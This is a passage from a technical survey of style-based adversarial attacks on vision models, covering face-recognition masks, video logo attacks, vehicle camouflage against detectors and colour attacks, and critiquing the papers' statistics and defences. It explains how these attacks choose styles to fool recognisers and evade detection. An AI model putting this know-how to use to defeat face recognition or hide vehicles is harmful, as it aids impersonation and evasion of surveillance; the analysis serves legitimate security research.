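Each candidate $S_k$ has an adjustable weight $w_k$. The softmax formula on the right turns the weights into positive shares $h_k$ that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the mixture favours the candidate with the largest weight. For three candidates with weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the shares are as follows.

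| Temperature | First style | Second style | Third style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |

The formula above is the standard softmax. Gong and colleagues print a version that divides each exponential by τ after computing it, so τ cancels out and the shares are always those in the bottom row. This is evidently a misprint, because they set τ to 0.1 to bring the mixture close to a single style. If their code followed the printed formula, that setting had no effect.

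All the weights start at zero, which gives every style an equal share. In each round, the generator produces a mask from the current mixture, and the method computes the total loss and updates the generator and the weights with their respective gradients. A style gains weight when a slightly larger share of it would lower the loss. After training, the attacker keeps only the style with the largest weight.

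The method mixes the candidate style images before the generator runs, so each round produces one mask regardless of the number of candidates. Training a separate generator for each of 20 styles, at about three hours per run, would take 60 hours for a single target. For 50 targets, separate generators would take about four months, while this method would take about six days.

One weakness of this shortcut is that the generator trains on a mixture of styles but must finally work with a single one. In the example, the leading style makes up only two-thirds of the mixture even at the lower temperature. For one of three styles to reach a share of 99%, its weight would have to exceed each of the others by about 0.53. Gong and colleagues do not report the final shares, so it is unclear how much the mask changes when the other styles are dropped.

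Adding images together can also cancel their textures instead of combining them. If one candidate has black and white stripes and another has the same stripes with the colours swapped, an equal mixture is plain grey. A style's weight could therefore fall because it mixes badly with the others, even if it would have worked well alone. The generator and the weights also change together, so a style that has a high weight early on influences the generator, which may put the other styles at a disadvantage.

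### How well the masks worked

In digital tests with four targets, SASMask succeeded between 84.4% and 98.8% of the time. AdvMask, an earlier attack that optimises a hand-picked starting pattern, succeeded between 78.5% and 98.6%. SASMask had the higher success rate on every target, by 0.2 to 5.9 percentage points.

The gap widened as the number of targets rose to 50. SASMask's average stayed near 90%, while AdvMask's fell from 88.4% to 69.8%. This fits the argument that one starting pattern does not suit every target. However, the two methods also use different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the style choice.

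Gong and colleagues compared the optimised style with single styles chosen by hand, and report that the optimiser found the style in the set that most threatened the recogniser. They show the success rates and SSIM scores in a figure, but do not discuss how large the advantage was or whether it held for other targets. They also do not give the set's size, *K*, in the text. The result is much more impressive if the set was large, because a random guess would find the best of three styles a third of the time but the best of 20 only one time in 20.

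SASMask had a 98.8% success rate on the easiest target, so a better style could hardly have raised it. Removing every loss that keeps the mask stealthy raised it only to 99.7%. The harder targets, with success rates around 85%, leave more room for improvement.

The impersonation seems to come almost entirely from the adversarial loss rather than the style. In the test with 50 targets, impersonation succeeded 3.5% of the time with the "original" masks (apparently styled masks before the attack) and 6.1% of the time without a mask. The choice of style can still matter, because some styles may be better starting points for the attack or hide the perturbation better.

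For the physical test, the researchers filmed five women and five men wearing printed masks from the front and both sides. SASMask fooled the recogniser in 85.25% of 400 frames, AdvMask in 76.75%, and ordinary patterned masks in 7.25%. Surgical masks fooled it in 3% of 100 frames. Ten wearers are enough to show that SASMask and AdvMask both work far better than ordinary masks, but too few to measure SASMask's 34-frame lead over AdvMask precisely, because frames of the same person in the same mask look much alike. The test used the recogniser that the masks had been optimised against.

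Gong and colleagues also submitted digital images to three commercial face-recognition services. The average similarity to the target rose from 9.39 to 33.86 on Baidu, from 11.01 to 38.23 on Tencent and from 49.26 to 85.86 on iFLYTEK. They do not give the services' acceptance thresholds with these scores, so it is unknown how many faces would have passed as the target.

### Making a style image from random colours

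SASMask needs gradients and a set of candidate pictures. LogoStyleFool, the video attack that adds a restyled logo, needs neither. It makes its own style images by querying the classifier, then uses reinforcement learning to choose among them. The attack in *LogoStyleFool* has three stages:

1. It makes five style images. Each begins as a small grid of random colours, which the attack enlarges to fill the video frame. The search changes blocks of the grid and keeps the changes that make the target label more probable, until the classifier predicts that label.
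2. It chooses one of the five style images, one of 100 logos, one of five sizes and a position in the frame.
3. It searches for small changes to the pixels of the restyled logo until the video gets the wrong label or the attack reaches its limit of 300,000 queries.

There are more than 16 million combinations in the second stage, far too many to test. Reinforcement learning deals with this by trial and error. A small network proposes combinations, receives a score, called the reward, for each resulting video and becomes more likely to propose choices that scored well. In a targeted attack, the reward is

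$$R = \log p_t - 0.004\,A - 0.2\,d$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target label, *A* the logo's area in pixels and *d* its distance in pixels from the nearest corner of the frame.

The largest logo is 32 pixels across and has an area penalty of 4.1, while the smallest is 24 pixels across and has a penalty of 2.3. The largest therefore gets a higher reward only if it makes the target label about six times as probable as the smallest does. Moving a logo ten pixels away from the corner lowers the reward by 2, so the target label must become about 7.4 times as probable to make up for it. The reward does not measure whether the logo's colours or texture look plausible.

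The researchers also ignore whether the style image looks natural, because nobody sees it. But the logo takes on its colours and textures, so an odd style image can produce an odd logo. They found that logos made of letters usually looked more natural after restyling than complex patterns did. A tree textured with random coloured blocks would arouse suspicion, but an unfamiliar logo might not, because logos come in so many colours.

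The targeted attack also seems to need more access than the researchers assume. They say the attacker sees only the top label and its probability, but the search for a style image and the reward both use the target label's probability, which the attacker could not see while another label ranked first.

### What the search for a style image achieved

SLA (Stylized Logo Attack), from *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, keeps the three stages but changes the search. It picks a random square in the image and raises or lowers all the values in it by the same amount, then keeps whichever change makes the target label more probable. It uses the same kind of search to perturb the logo at the end.

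The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded on 100 videos from each collection. Sparse-RS, one of the attacks used for comparison, adds a similarly sized patch of random colours, with no logo or style transfer.

| Videos and classifier | LogoStyleFool | SLA | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 44 | 65 | 57 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 46 | 76 | 71 |
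| HMDB-51, I3D | 43 | 66 | 74 |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 22 | 39 | 59 |
| Kinetics-400, I3D | 20 | 33 | 31 |
| Kinetics-700, C3D | 24 | 54 | 54 |
| Kinetics-700, I3D | 22 | 35 | 34 |

SLA beats LogoStyleFool everywhere in this table, but part of its lead may come from how the researchers ran the older attack. In the original paper, two versions of LogoStyleFool succeeded on 63% and 73% of HMDB-51 videos with C3D, and on 69% and 64% with I3D. Those rates are much higher than the 46% and 43% here, and a different random sample of 100 videos would rarely change them so much. SLA's 66% on I3D is not a clear improvement over the original figures.

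The comparison with Sparse-RS is more informative about style. Averaged over the eight tests, Sparse-RS's unstyled patch succeeded 54% of the time and SLA's patch 53%. Style transfer therefore gives no obvious advantage in fooling the classifier, and its main benefit must be disguise. SLA still did well to match the unstyled patch, because its own patch also has to look like a logo.

Before the final search, the best combination of style, logo, size and position succeeded in only 5% to 14% of SLA's targeted attacks, compared with 80% to 96% of its untargeted ones. The classifier gives each style image the target label when the image fills the frame, but most of that effect disappears once the attack copies only the image's style onto a small logo. StyleFool's confidence score has a similar weakness because it also measures the classifier's response to a whole picture.

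Both papers tested what happens when the attack skips the first stage and uses random style images, on UCF-101 with C3D.

| | LogoStyleFool, full | LogoStyleFool, random style | SLA, full | SLA, random style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 49% | 29% | 65% | 31% |
| Queries per targeted success | 26,382 | 42,250 | 9,288 | 15,972 |
| Untargeted success | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Queries per untargeted success | 3,309 | 1,195 | 3,314 | 2,738 |

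These results are good evidence that optimising the style image helps targeted attacks. If each test used 100 videos, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 and 34 percentage points. Making the five images takes about 2,000 to 2,600 queries, far fewer than the attacks save later. But random images are a weak baseline. Neither paper compares its optimised images with real photographs of the target class, so the results do not show whether making a style image works better than ranking existing ones.

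In untargeted attacks, the first stage took only about one query, because the classifier already gave nearly every random image a label different from the video's. The full method was therefore using random style images too, so it is odd that both papers conclude that random style images improve efficiency. The difference of more than 2,000 queries in LogoStyleFool must come from something else, such as a few difficult videos, so query averages of this size are weak evidence.

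There is little evidence that having several style images to choose from helps. LogoStyleFool succeeded on 8 of 20 videos with one style image, 11 with five and 8 with nine. SLA succeeded on 8 with one image and 12 with five. These samples are too small to show whether the second choice adds anything to the first search.

*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* tests the finished videos on people, which is the right test because viewers never see the style image itself. Fifty participants rated the naturalness of 15 clean and 15 attacked videos, and they rated the clean ones only slightly higher. In a separate test, people rated how hard it was to notice an anomaly on a scale from 1 to 5. Logos in the corner scored 4.2 and logos in the centre 2.7. Position clearly matters, but the researchers did not vary the style image, so a different one might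 have made the logo look more natural or more suspicious.

### Changing the style without a style image

A style image affects these attacks only through the statistics that a network computes from it. In principle, an attacker could skip the picture and adjust the statistics directly, which is what Xu and colleagues do. Their feature-space attack passes the original image through the early part of VGG-19 and describes its style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel, as AdaIN does. It then changes the responses $F_{kc}$ of channel *c* at every position *k*:

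$$F'_{kc} = a_c\,(F_{kc} - \mu_c) + b_c\,\mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the channel's mean, $b_c$ multiplies that mean and $a_c$ multiplies the spread around it. Both factors stay between 1/1.5 and 1.5 in untargeted attacks and between 1/2 and 2 in targeted attacks. If a channel's responses are 1 and 2, its mean is 1.5. Setting $a_c$ to 1.5 and $b_c$ to 2/3 moves the mean to 1 and changes the responses to 0.25 and 1.75. The second response is still the stronger one, which helps preserve the content.

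On ImageNet photographs, the attack optimises two numbers for each of 512 channels, or 1,024 in total, instead of 150,528 pixel values. The adversarial loss pushes these numbers towards values that fool the classifier. A decoder turns the altered features back into a picture, and a content loss penalises any difference between the altered features and those of the decoded picture.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version with reference pictures. The attacker supplies several, called style prototypes, and the attack replaces the original means and standard deviations with a weighted mixture of the prototypes' values. Unlike SASMask, which mixes pixels and picks one picture at the end, this version mixes statistics and keeps the mixture. The swapped stripes that cancelled out when SASMask mixed pixels would therefore keep their spread.

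The paper reports that the two versions performed similarly, and it uses the one without prototypes by default. It does not give separate success rates or the number of prototypes, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the attack without prototypes is clearly strong, so an attacker does not need a reference picture to fool a classifier by changing an image's style.

Whether the results look natural depends on the strength of the change. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2021) showed people an original photograph and its altered version for three seconds and asked which was realistic. It tested 11 strengths, with the maximum factor ranging from 1 (no deliberate change) to 1.5. The table shows six of them.

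| Largest factor | Classifier's accuracy | People who chose the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| 1.1 | 51.6% | 48.6% |
| 1.2 | 23.4% | 38.0% |
| 1.3 | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| 1.4 | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 35.8% |

Xu and colleagues report that people chose the altered image 41.9% of the time on average, and conclude that the attack is largely imperceptible. That average includes pictures that had only passed through the decoder, as well as weak attacks that often failed. With a largest factor of 1.5, the strength they use for untargeted attacks elsewhere, people chose the altered image 35.8% of the time, so they could often tell which it was. Each percentage rests on about 500 choices, with a margin of error of roughly four points. A largest factor of 1.3 looks like a better compromise, since the classifier was right less than a tenth of the time and people were not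 clearly better at spotting the altered image than with no attack (43.2% against 47.8%, a difference within the margin of error).

In other tests, people preferred the feature-space attack's images 67% of the time over those of the earlier cAdv, the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues, and 89% of the time over those of an earlier attack that copies the style of artworks. All three attacks succeeded every time here. A free search can therefore produce more natural-looking images than an attack with a reference picture, at least when the reference is a painting. An attack whose reference was a photograph of the same kind of object in a different light would have been harder to beat.

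### What a reference picture supplies

Even the version without prototypes, in which the attacker chooses no style image, relies indirectly on reference pictures. Its decoder was trained on thousands of pairs of images of the same class, taking the content of one and the style of the other, and so learned how pictures of the same kind of object differ. Irshad and colleagues similarly trained their generator on photographs of damaged signs, so in both methods training data replaces the individual style image.

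A reference image can also introduce features that the original barely contains. The feature-space attack multiplies existing statistics, so it mostly exaggerates or weakens features that are already there. Suppose a channel that responds to rust has a mean of 0.1 on a clean sign and 3 on a photograph of a rusty one. Even with a factor of 2, the attack could raise the mean only to 0.2, while an attack that copies the rusty sign's statistics can reach 3. Loosening the limit on the factors would allow larger changes, but nothing would steer them towards rust.

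Real pictures also show which features occur together. A rusty surface has brown patches, rough edges and pits, so several channels change at once. The free search can raise the channel for brown and lower the channel for roughness, even if no real surface looks like that. With ten prototypes, the attack controls only nine independent shares for the means and nine for the standard deviations, and these shares determine the statistics of every channel. The mixture can still look strange, but the attack has far fewer ways to combine features that never occur together.

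Whether a reference picture helps depends on the kind of stealth the attacker needs. If a photograph has to look unedited, a small style change made without a reference may be enough, and using a reference may make the change needlessly large. To make a stop sign look like an ordinary weathered one, the attacker needs information about weathering. A photograph is the simplest source, although a generator trained on such photographs can also provide it. Nobody has compared styles made with and without a reference on the same objects, at equal success rates, with people judging the results.

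### STAR's claim of data-driven selection

STAR's style image is a fixed input, which Luo and colleagues took from ten artworks they had selected, although they describe the choice of style as data-driven. STAR doesn't weight competing styles as SASMask does, or run a search like LogoStyleFool's.

What STAR does optimise is transfer to other models. An attack may work on its surrogate only because the image sits in a very particular spot, where a slight change would restore the correct label. STAR looks for images that keep fooling the surrogate after such changes. At each step, an inner search finds the small perturbation that most weakens the attack, and an outer step then improves the image with that perturbation in place. (The printed formulas use the true label in both steps, which would push the image back towards a correct classification. This is evidently a mistake, as is a line of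 the algorithm that computes the adversarial loss with the smoothness formula.)

STAR's reported transfer to unseen models is high. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception-v3 84% of the time, DenseNet-201 91%, VGG-19 97%, MobileNet-v2 99% and AlexNet 100%. The average over these five is 94.2%, compared with 66.0% for AdvST, the earlier attack from which STAR takes its edge loss. With other surrogates, STAR's average on unseen models was between 88.6% and 94.2%. It was weaker against a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, succeeding 58% to 83% of the time.

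These are untargeted attacks, for which plain restyling is already effective. Ge and colleagues cut the mean accuracy of six classifiers to about 31% with random restyling and no adversarial loss. Luo and colleagues do not report how well their restyled images transfer without the adversarial loss, or whether they counted only photographs that each target model first labelled correctly. It is therefore unclear how much of the 94.2% comes from the new optimisation.

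Several figures in their text also disagree with their tables.

| Measure | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ResNet-50, the surrogate | 99% | 100% |
| Average success on other ImageNet models | 95% | 94.2% |
| Average success on CIFAR-100, by surrogate | 83% to 91% | 89% to 93% |
| SSIM | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| LPIPS | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Success without the adversarial loss | 71% | 85% |

The 95% matches the table only if the average includes ResNet-50, the surrogate model to which the attack had full access. This mistake is small, and it understates STAR's lead over AdvST, because including the surrogate raises AdvST's average more. The different SSIM and LPIPS scores might come from different sets of images. The last mismatch matters more because it leaves unclear whether the adversarial loss adds 14 or 28 percentage points to the success rate, and therefore how much the style achieves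 alone.

Removing the style loss instead lowered success from 99% to 72%, which suggests that style helps cause the errors as well as disguising them. If so, some artworks should work better than others. Luo and colleagues could check this by reporting their existing results separately for each of the ten artworks.

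## Matching the style to the object and its surroundings

A style image from a pool, or one made from random colours, has no particular connection to the place where people will see the result. An attacker can instead start from what people expect to see there. Dust is unremarkable on a car parked on a farm track, and a photograph of the car already shows what the local dust looks like. (StyleFool's colour score also favours inconspicuous styles, but it only compares a candidate's colours with those of the video under attack.)

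People's expectations also depend on the object. Fire engines, for example, are often red wherever they are. Existing attacks mostly use knowledge of either the place or the object.

### A style taken from the scene

Duan and colleagues hoped that segmentation would automate the choice of style, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* shows how it can. The attack repaints a vehicle in a photograph so that a detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds, misses the vehicle. The attack can find a style in two ways, neither of which needs a hand-picked image.

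The image-level mode copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings. It widens the vehicle's outline, removes the vehicle itself and uses the remaining band of pixels as the reference. The scene-level mode copies something typical of that kind of place, in four steps:

1. MoonDream, a small vision-language model, describes the type of scene in every photograph.
2. GPT-4o reduces the long list of answers to five types, and MoonDream assigns each photograph to one of them.
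3. MoonDream lists the objects in each photograph, which shows what is common in each type of scene.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a picture containing one common object, such as a house for residential areas. A segmentation model cuts out the house, and its surface becomes the reference.

It is unclear whether a language model picks the object in the last step, as described in the main text, or the researchers do, as described in the appendix.

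The researchers then train a network to repaint vehicles in the style of the reference. Their style loss compares only the average response of each channel in the two regions, which is even cruder than comparing means and variances, as AdaIN does. Another loss keeps the lightness of each pixel close to the original, which preserves the vehicle's shape. Since much of a surface's texture consists of small changes in lightness, the attack probably transfers colour better than texture. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that the repainted vehicles match the references well in hue but can differ in shading and saturation.

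They tested the attack on 400 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 728 aerial photographs of part of New Zealand from LINZ. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or draws boxes in the wrong place. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents Diff-PGD, a style-based attack that uses an image generator to keep its results realistic. Where the table gives two figures for AdvCam or Diff-PGD, they are for the image-level and scene-level references.

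| Photographs and detector | Unaltered | AdvCam | Diff-PGD | New attack, image-level | New attack, scene-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 64.7, 66.4 | 61.1, 64.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 70.5, 68.3 | 68.5, 68.5 | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 90.5, 88.6 | 73.2, 66.4 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 84.1, 80.8 | 62.3, 59.6 | 13.7 | 11.1 |

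The new attack is much stronger than AdvCam and Diff-PGD, but the choice of reference does not explain the difference, because those two took their references from the same places, as square patches. They were designed to attack classifiers, and they optimise one image at a time, whereas the new network learned from thousands of photographs in the same collections.

The attack also works on models it was not trained against. It lowered other detectors' average precision by at least 47 points. When asked whether a COCO photograph contained a vehicle, vision-language models were right 87.5% of the time before the attack and about 32% afterwards.

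That last result raises a problem with matching the surroundings. If people also overlook a boat painted like water, their label for the picture has changed, and the attack no longer preserves content. This would suit an attacker who wants to hide a vehicle from everyone, but it does not fit any of the three senses of stealthiness, because in all of them people see the object and find nothing wrong with it. The user studies cannot show whether people would overlook the vehicles, because the instructions marked the vehicle with a box.

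In the study of how well the vehicles matched the reference, participants chose the new attack 53.1% of the time in image-level mode and 85.3% in scene-level mode, compared with 36.5% and 11.7% for Diff-PGD. In another study, participants chose which of three edited vehicles looked most natural in the scene. They preferred the full image-level attack to versions with part of the training removed 71.4% of the time on LINZ and 94.6% on COCO. Both studies compared edited vehicles only with one another.

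### Does it matter which part of the scene supplies the style?

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* includes a rare comparison of different references under the same attack. The researchers replaced every scene-level concept with another, such as "building" with "platform" in COCO's urban scenes and "water" with "beach" in its lake scenes.

| Photographs and detector | First set of concepts | Alternative set |
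|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 12.5 | 20.2 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 11.1 | 14.5 |

The differences in average precision are 2.7 to 7.7 points, which is small compared with the attack's total effect of about 70 to 87 points. Some of that variation may come from retraining the network rather than from the concepts. The averages could also hide larger differences within one type of scene. Still, the adversarial training seems to work with most references, as Bhattad and colleagues found for texture.

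The method applies its own criterion loosely, choosing concepts that belong in the place without checking whether their surfaces belong on a vehicle. For parking lots, the first set of concepts has the network make cars look like trees. Trees do grow in parking lots, but nobody expects to see a car that looks like one. The alternative set uses "parking lot" as the concept for farmland.

### A texture for a chosen landscape

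In *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, Cai, Di and colleagues (2024) chose one desert image and one jungle image by hand and computed a vehicle texture in each style. The method wraps a texture around a 3D model of a car, renders the car from many angles and adjusts the texture to reduce a sum of losses, including a Gram-matrix style loss, an adversarial loss against the YOLOv3 detector and a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Unlike an edited photograph, the texture covers the car from every side.

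Across five detectors, the desert texture had an average attack success rate of 45.5% and the jungle texture 43.8%. Random noise painted on the car reached 29.7%, so much of the effect may come from covering the car in any unusual pattern. FCA, an earlier attack not designed for stealth, reached 51.7%.

The two results are similar, which again suggests that the choice of landscape matters little for fooling detectors. It should matter a great deal for fooling people, but Cai and colleagues measured stealth only with automatic scores. These scores compare each picture with the original scene, which apparently had no car in it, since even a car in ordinary paint scored only 0.855 on SSIM in the desert. The desert texture scored 0.883 and random noise 0.881. In the jungle, ordinary paint had the highest score. It seems unlikely that a car covered in random noise is almost as well hidden in a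 desert as one painted to match the sand.

The researchers also printed the textures and put them on 1:24 scale model cars. In photographs of the cars, LPIPS differed more clearly between textures, at 0.335 for the desert texture and 0.488 for ordinary paint. The precision of the YOLOv5 detector, the share of its detections that were correct, fell from 87.5% for ordinary paint to 26.3% and 27.3% for the two camouflages. Cai and colleagues point out that precision leaves out vehicles the detector misses altogether, which is how most of their successful attacks worked.

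### Colours that suit the object

Knowledge about objects can also supply a style. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) changes colours only within ranges that people perceive as natural. According to *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), this required choosing four sensitive categories by hand: sky, water, plants and people. The later paper's own attack, NCF, replaces the hand-written rule with a library.

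Yuan and colleagues built the library from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled every region. For each of 150 kinds of object, they sorted the examples into 20 groups by colour and kept the colours of one real object from each group. To attack a photograph, NCF finds the objects in it, draws one of the 20 sets of colours at random for each and combines the draws in proportion to the objects' areas. It then shifts the photograph's colours towards this mixture:

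$$x' = T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^\top=\Sigma_H$$

Here *x* is the colour of a pixel, as three numbers, and $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the photograph and the mixture. The matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ describe how much the three numbers vary and how they vary together, and *T* is a 3-by-3 matrix that converts the photograph's pattern of variation into the mixture's. With one number per pixel, the transformation shifts and stretches the values. If the photograph has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the mixture has 60 and 20, a pixel at 55 moves to 60 + 2×5 = 70.

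The same *T* applies to the whole photograph, so the colours drawn for an object need not end up on that object. Suppose a red car fills half the picture and a white wall fills the other half, and NCF draws white for the car and the same red for the wall. Both colours are natural for their objects, but the mixture is still half red and half white, as in the photograph, so nothing changes. With other draws, a colour drawn for the wall could end up on the car.

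This may help explain why people rated NCF's images as more obviously edited than those from the other five attacks that Fazlija and colleagues compared. NCF also searches for the colours that most mislead a surrogate model, which are probably not the most typical ones. Yuan and colleagues had relied on NIMA, an automatic image-quality score, which was only slightly lower for the attacked images than for the originals.

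Their experiments give unusually clear evidence that choosing among natural styles can make an attack stronger. The table shows the percentage of images each model got wrong. Inception-v3 was the surrogate, and the search did not use the other two models.

| Colours | Inception-v3 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.2 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| One random draw | 27.3 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| Best of 50 draws | 51.6 | 42.2 | 33.0 |
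| Best of ten sets of 50 | 66.1 | 47.2 | 39.1 |
| Full attack, which also fine-tunes *T* | 83.8 | 57.7 | 47.7 |

Using the best of 500 random draws instead of a single draw added 39 percentage points on the surrogate, Inception-v3, and 15 to 16 on the other two models. Some of the benefit is specific to Inception-v3, but a substantial part transfers to the other models. Most attacks that use a style image lack such a comparison with random choice, although this comparison covers only colour and untargeted errors.

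### Replacing the picture with a prompt

A text-to-image model lets the attacker describe a style instead of finding a picture of it. *Diffusion Attack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "A summer night filled with stars" and uses the resulting picture as the style image. It then applies Gram-matrix style transfer and an adversarial loss against Inception-v3. A T-shirt styled with the starry prompt was classified as an "umbrella" with 96.05% confidence, and a backpack styled with the prompt "Gradient black and white" was classified as a "zebra" with 93.59%.

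Guo and colleagues show four such examples and report no overall success rate. Their automatic quality scores are higher than those of two earlier attacks, but they do not compare prompts. The zebra example suggests that the choice of prompt can matter for a targeted attack. Black and white is an obvious choice for "zebra", but a person still had to think of it.

A generator produces a different picture each time it is given the same prompt, such as "starry night", so the attacker still has many images to choose from. *CNCA* takes a description of the style from the user and searches for the most effective vehicle texture that the generator can produce from it.

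Adversarial makeup has gone through the same change. These methods alter photographs of faces so that recognition systems cannot identify the people in them, and makeup is a good disguise because people expect to see it on a face. *DiffAM* (2024) copies the makeup from a reference photograph, first removing it from that photograph so that it can compare the face with and without makeup. *MASQUE* treats the need for a reference as a limitation and lets the user describe the makeup in words. A manual choice is arguably desirable here, since people protecting their own photographs will want a say in how they look.

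A prompt still requires a human choice, since choosing between "rust" and "snow" for a stop sign takes the same knowledge of the season and place as choosing between two style images. The scene-level vehicle attack automates more of this choice by using models to derive most of the prompt from the photographs. People still decide what to ask those models, but only once for a whole collection.

| Method | Automatic | Left to a person |
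|---|---|---|
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, image-level | The reference for each photograph | How wide a band to copy |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, scene-level | Scene types, lists of objects and the reference picture | The questions and perhaps the final concept |
| Cai and colleagues | The texture on all sides of the vehicle | The style image |
| Yuan and colleagues | The objects, their colours and the search | Which photographs to build the library from |
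| Guo and colleagues | The style image | The prompt |

Both modes of the vehicle attack also used vehicle outlines included in the datasets. For a new photograph, a segmentation model would have to produce the outlines.

### A vehicle that moves

The image-level mode suits a parked vehicle, and even then it works better in aerial photographs than in street-level ones. The band around a car shows the ground beside it when seen from above, but at street level it may include a distant hill, a shop and part of a pedestrian. The researchers report that this makes the style less coherent.

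The scene-level mode is designed for vehicles that move. The test placed two camouflaged vehicles from each type of scene in front of five new backgrounds of the same type, with varied weather and seasons. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 99.5 with the original vehicles to 38.2 with the camouflaged ones, so the attack still worked against new backgrounds, though it seems to have lost some strength. The test did not include vehicles outside their type of scene, and nobody asked people whether the vehicles still looked natural.

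A car that moves between places needs a compromise style, and the criterion does not determine which one. Suppose that sand-coloured camouflage makes 5% of people suspicious in the desert and 40% in town, while plain grey paint makes 15% suspicious in both. If three-quarters of the car's observers are in the desert, camouflage makes slightly fewer people suspicious on average, at just under 14%. An attacker worried about the worst place should choose grey. Knowledge of what cars usually look like applies wherever the car goes, unlike knowledge of a single place.

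### Camouflage on a city street

Tests should measure whether a texture fools detectors and whether it fools people in the same setting, because a jungle pattern that hides a car in a jungle would stand out on a shopping street. Cai and colleagues measured attack success on images from Carla, an urban driving simulator, but scored stealth in separate desert and jungle scenes. Their results therefore don't rule out that a texture fools detectors mainly in places where people would easily notice it.

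Taking the style image from the street can still make an object conspicuous. The scene-level mode pairs urban scenes with buildings, and people would notice a car painted like a brick wall. A taxi livery or road dirt would be a better choice, but finding such a style requires knowing what cars look like in cities. An attacker could learn this from photographs of other cars on similar streets, which neither mode uses.

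### A scene that does not mislead the model

The style that fits best may have little effect on the model. On COCO, scene-based restyling without the adversarial loss lowered average precision by only 18 to 21 points. On LINZ, ViTDet's score fell from 97.8 to 85.2 with the image-level reference and to 52.9 with the scene-level one. Some natural references therefore lower the score much more than others.

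The adversarial loss can make up the difference, but this weakens the disguise somewhat. The researchers found that the network shifted the vehicles' colours to fool the detector while barely changing the style loss, so they had to add a loss that keeps the colours close to those from the earlier, non-adversarial training.

An attacker could also keep several references that suit the scene and use a surrogate model to find the most misleading one, as NCF does with colours. For a car in a village, the references might be mud, dust, faded paint and fallen leaves. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* already provides a small pool of this kind in its two sets of concepts, but it uses each set as a whole and does not choose between the concepts for each scene.

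## Defences against changes of style

Most defences for image classifiers assume that the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Randomised smoothing shows how much this leaves out, because it comes with a guarantee. The classifier labels many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and gives the most common label as its answer. If that label wins a share *p* of the copies, no change with an L2 norm below

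$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into standard deviations of the normal curve (99% becomes 2.33). With σ at 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a label that wins 99% of the copies is safe within a radius of 0.58.

Raising every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by the smallest step an 8-bit file can record produces a change with an L2 norm of 1.52, already outside that radius. A restyling that moves each value by 30 steps has a norm of about 46. Extending the guarantee that far with the same share of votes would require noise with a standard deviation of about 20, which is 20 times the full range of a pixel value and would make the picture unrecognisable. The classifier may still be right outside the radius, but only testing it on restyled images can show this.

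### StyleFool against video defences

Cao and colleagues ran such tests on StyleFool and three conventional video attacks. The ranges cover two classifiers and two collections of videos.

| Defence | Measure | StyleFool | Conventional attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Accuracy on attacked videos | 7–13% | 34–52% |
| AdvIT | Detection score (AUC) | 52–58% | 92–99% |
| ComDefend | Attacked videos restored to their original label | 34–53% | 74–95% |

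The smoothed classifiers were right on only 54% to 66% of unattacked videos, so smoothing was costly even without an attack.

AdvIT checks whether each frame is consistent with the ones before it. It predicts each frame by moving the pixels of earlier frames along the estimated motion, then compares the classifier's output on the predicted and actual frames. A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random attacked video a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance. StyleFool's temporal loss removes much of the inconsistency that AdvIT relies on.

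ComDefend compresses the video with one network and rebuilds it with another to try to remove the perturbation. On the I3D classifier, it undid about half of the attacks, 53% on one collection and 48% on the other. Cao and colleagues describe these results as close to blind guessing, but the collections have 101 and 51 classes, so a blind guess would restore the right label only 1% or 2% of the time. ComDefend may have removed the small perturbation from StyleFool's final search and left the restyling, which often isn't enough to fool the classifier by itself. Running ComDefend on videos that had only been restyled would test this explanation.

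A fourth defence, a detector of computer-generated images, caught 27% to 29% of the attacked videos and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real ones. It has some use as a first filter, even though its designers had trained it on a different kind of generated image.

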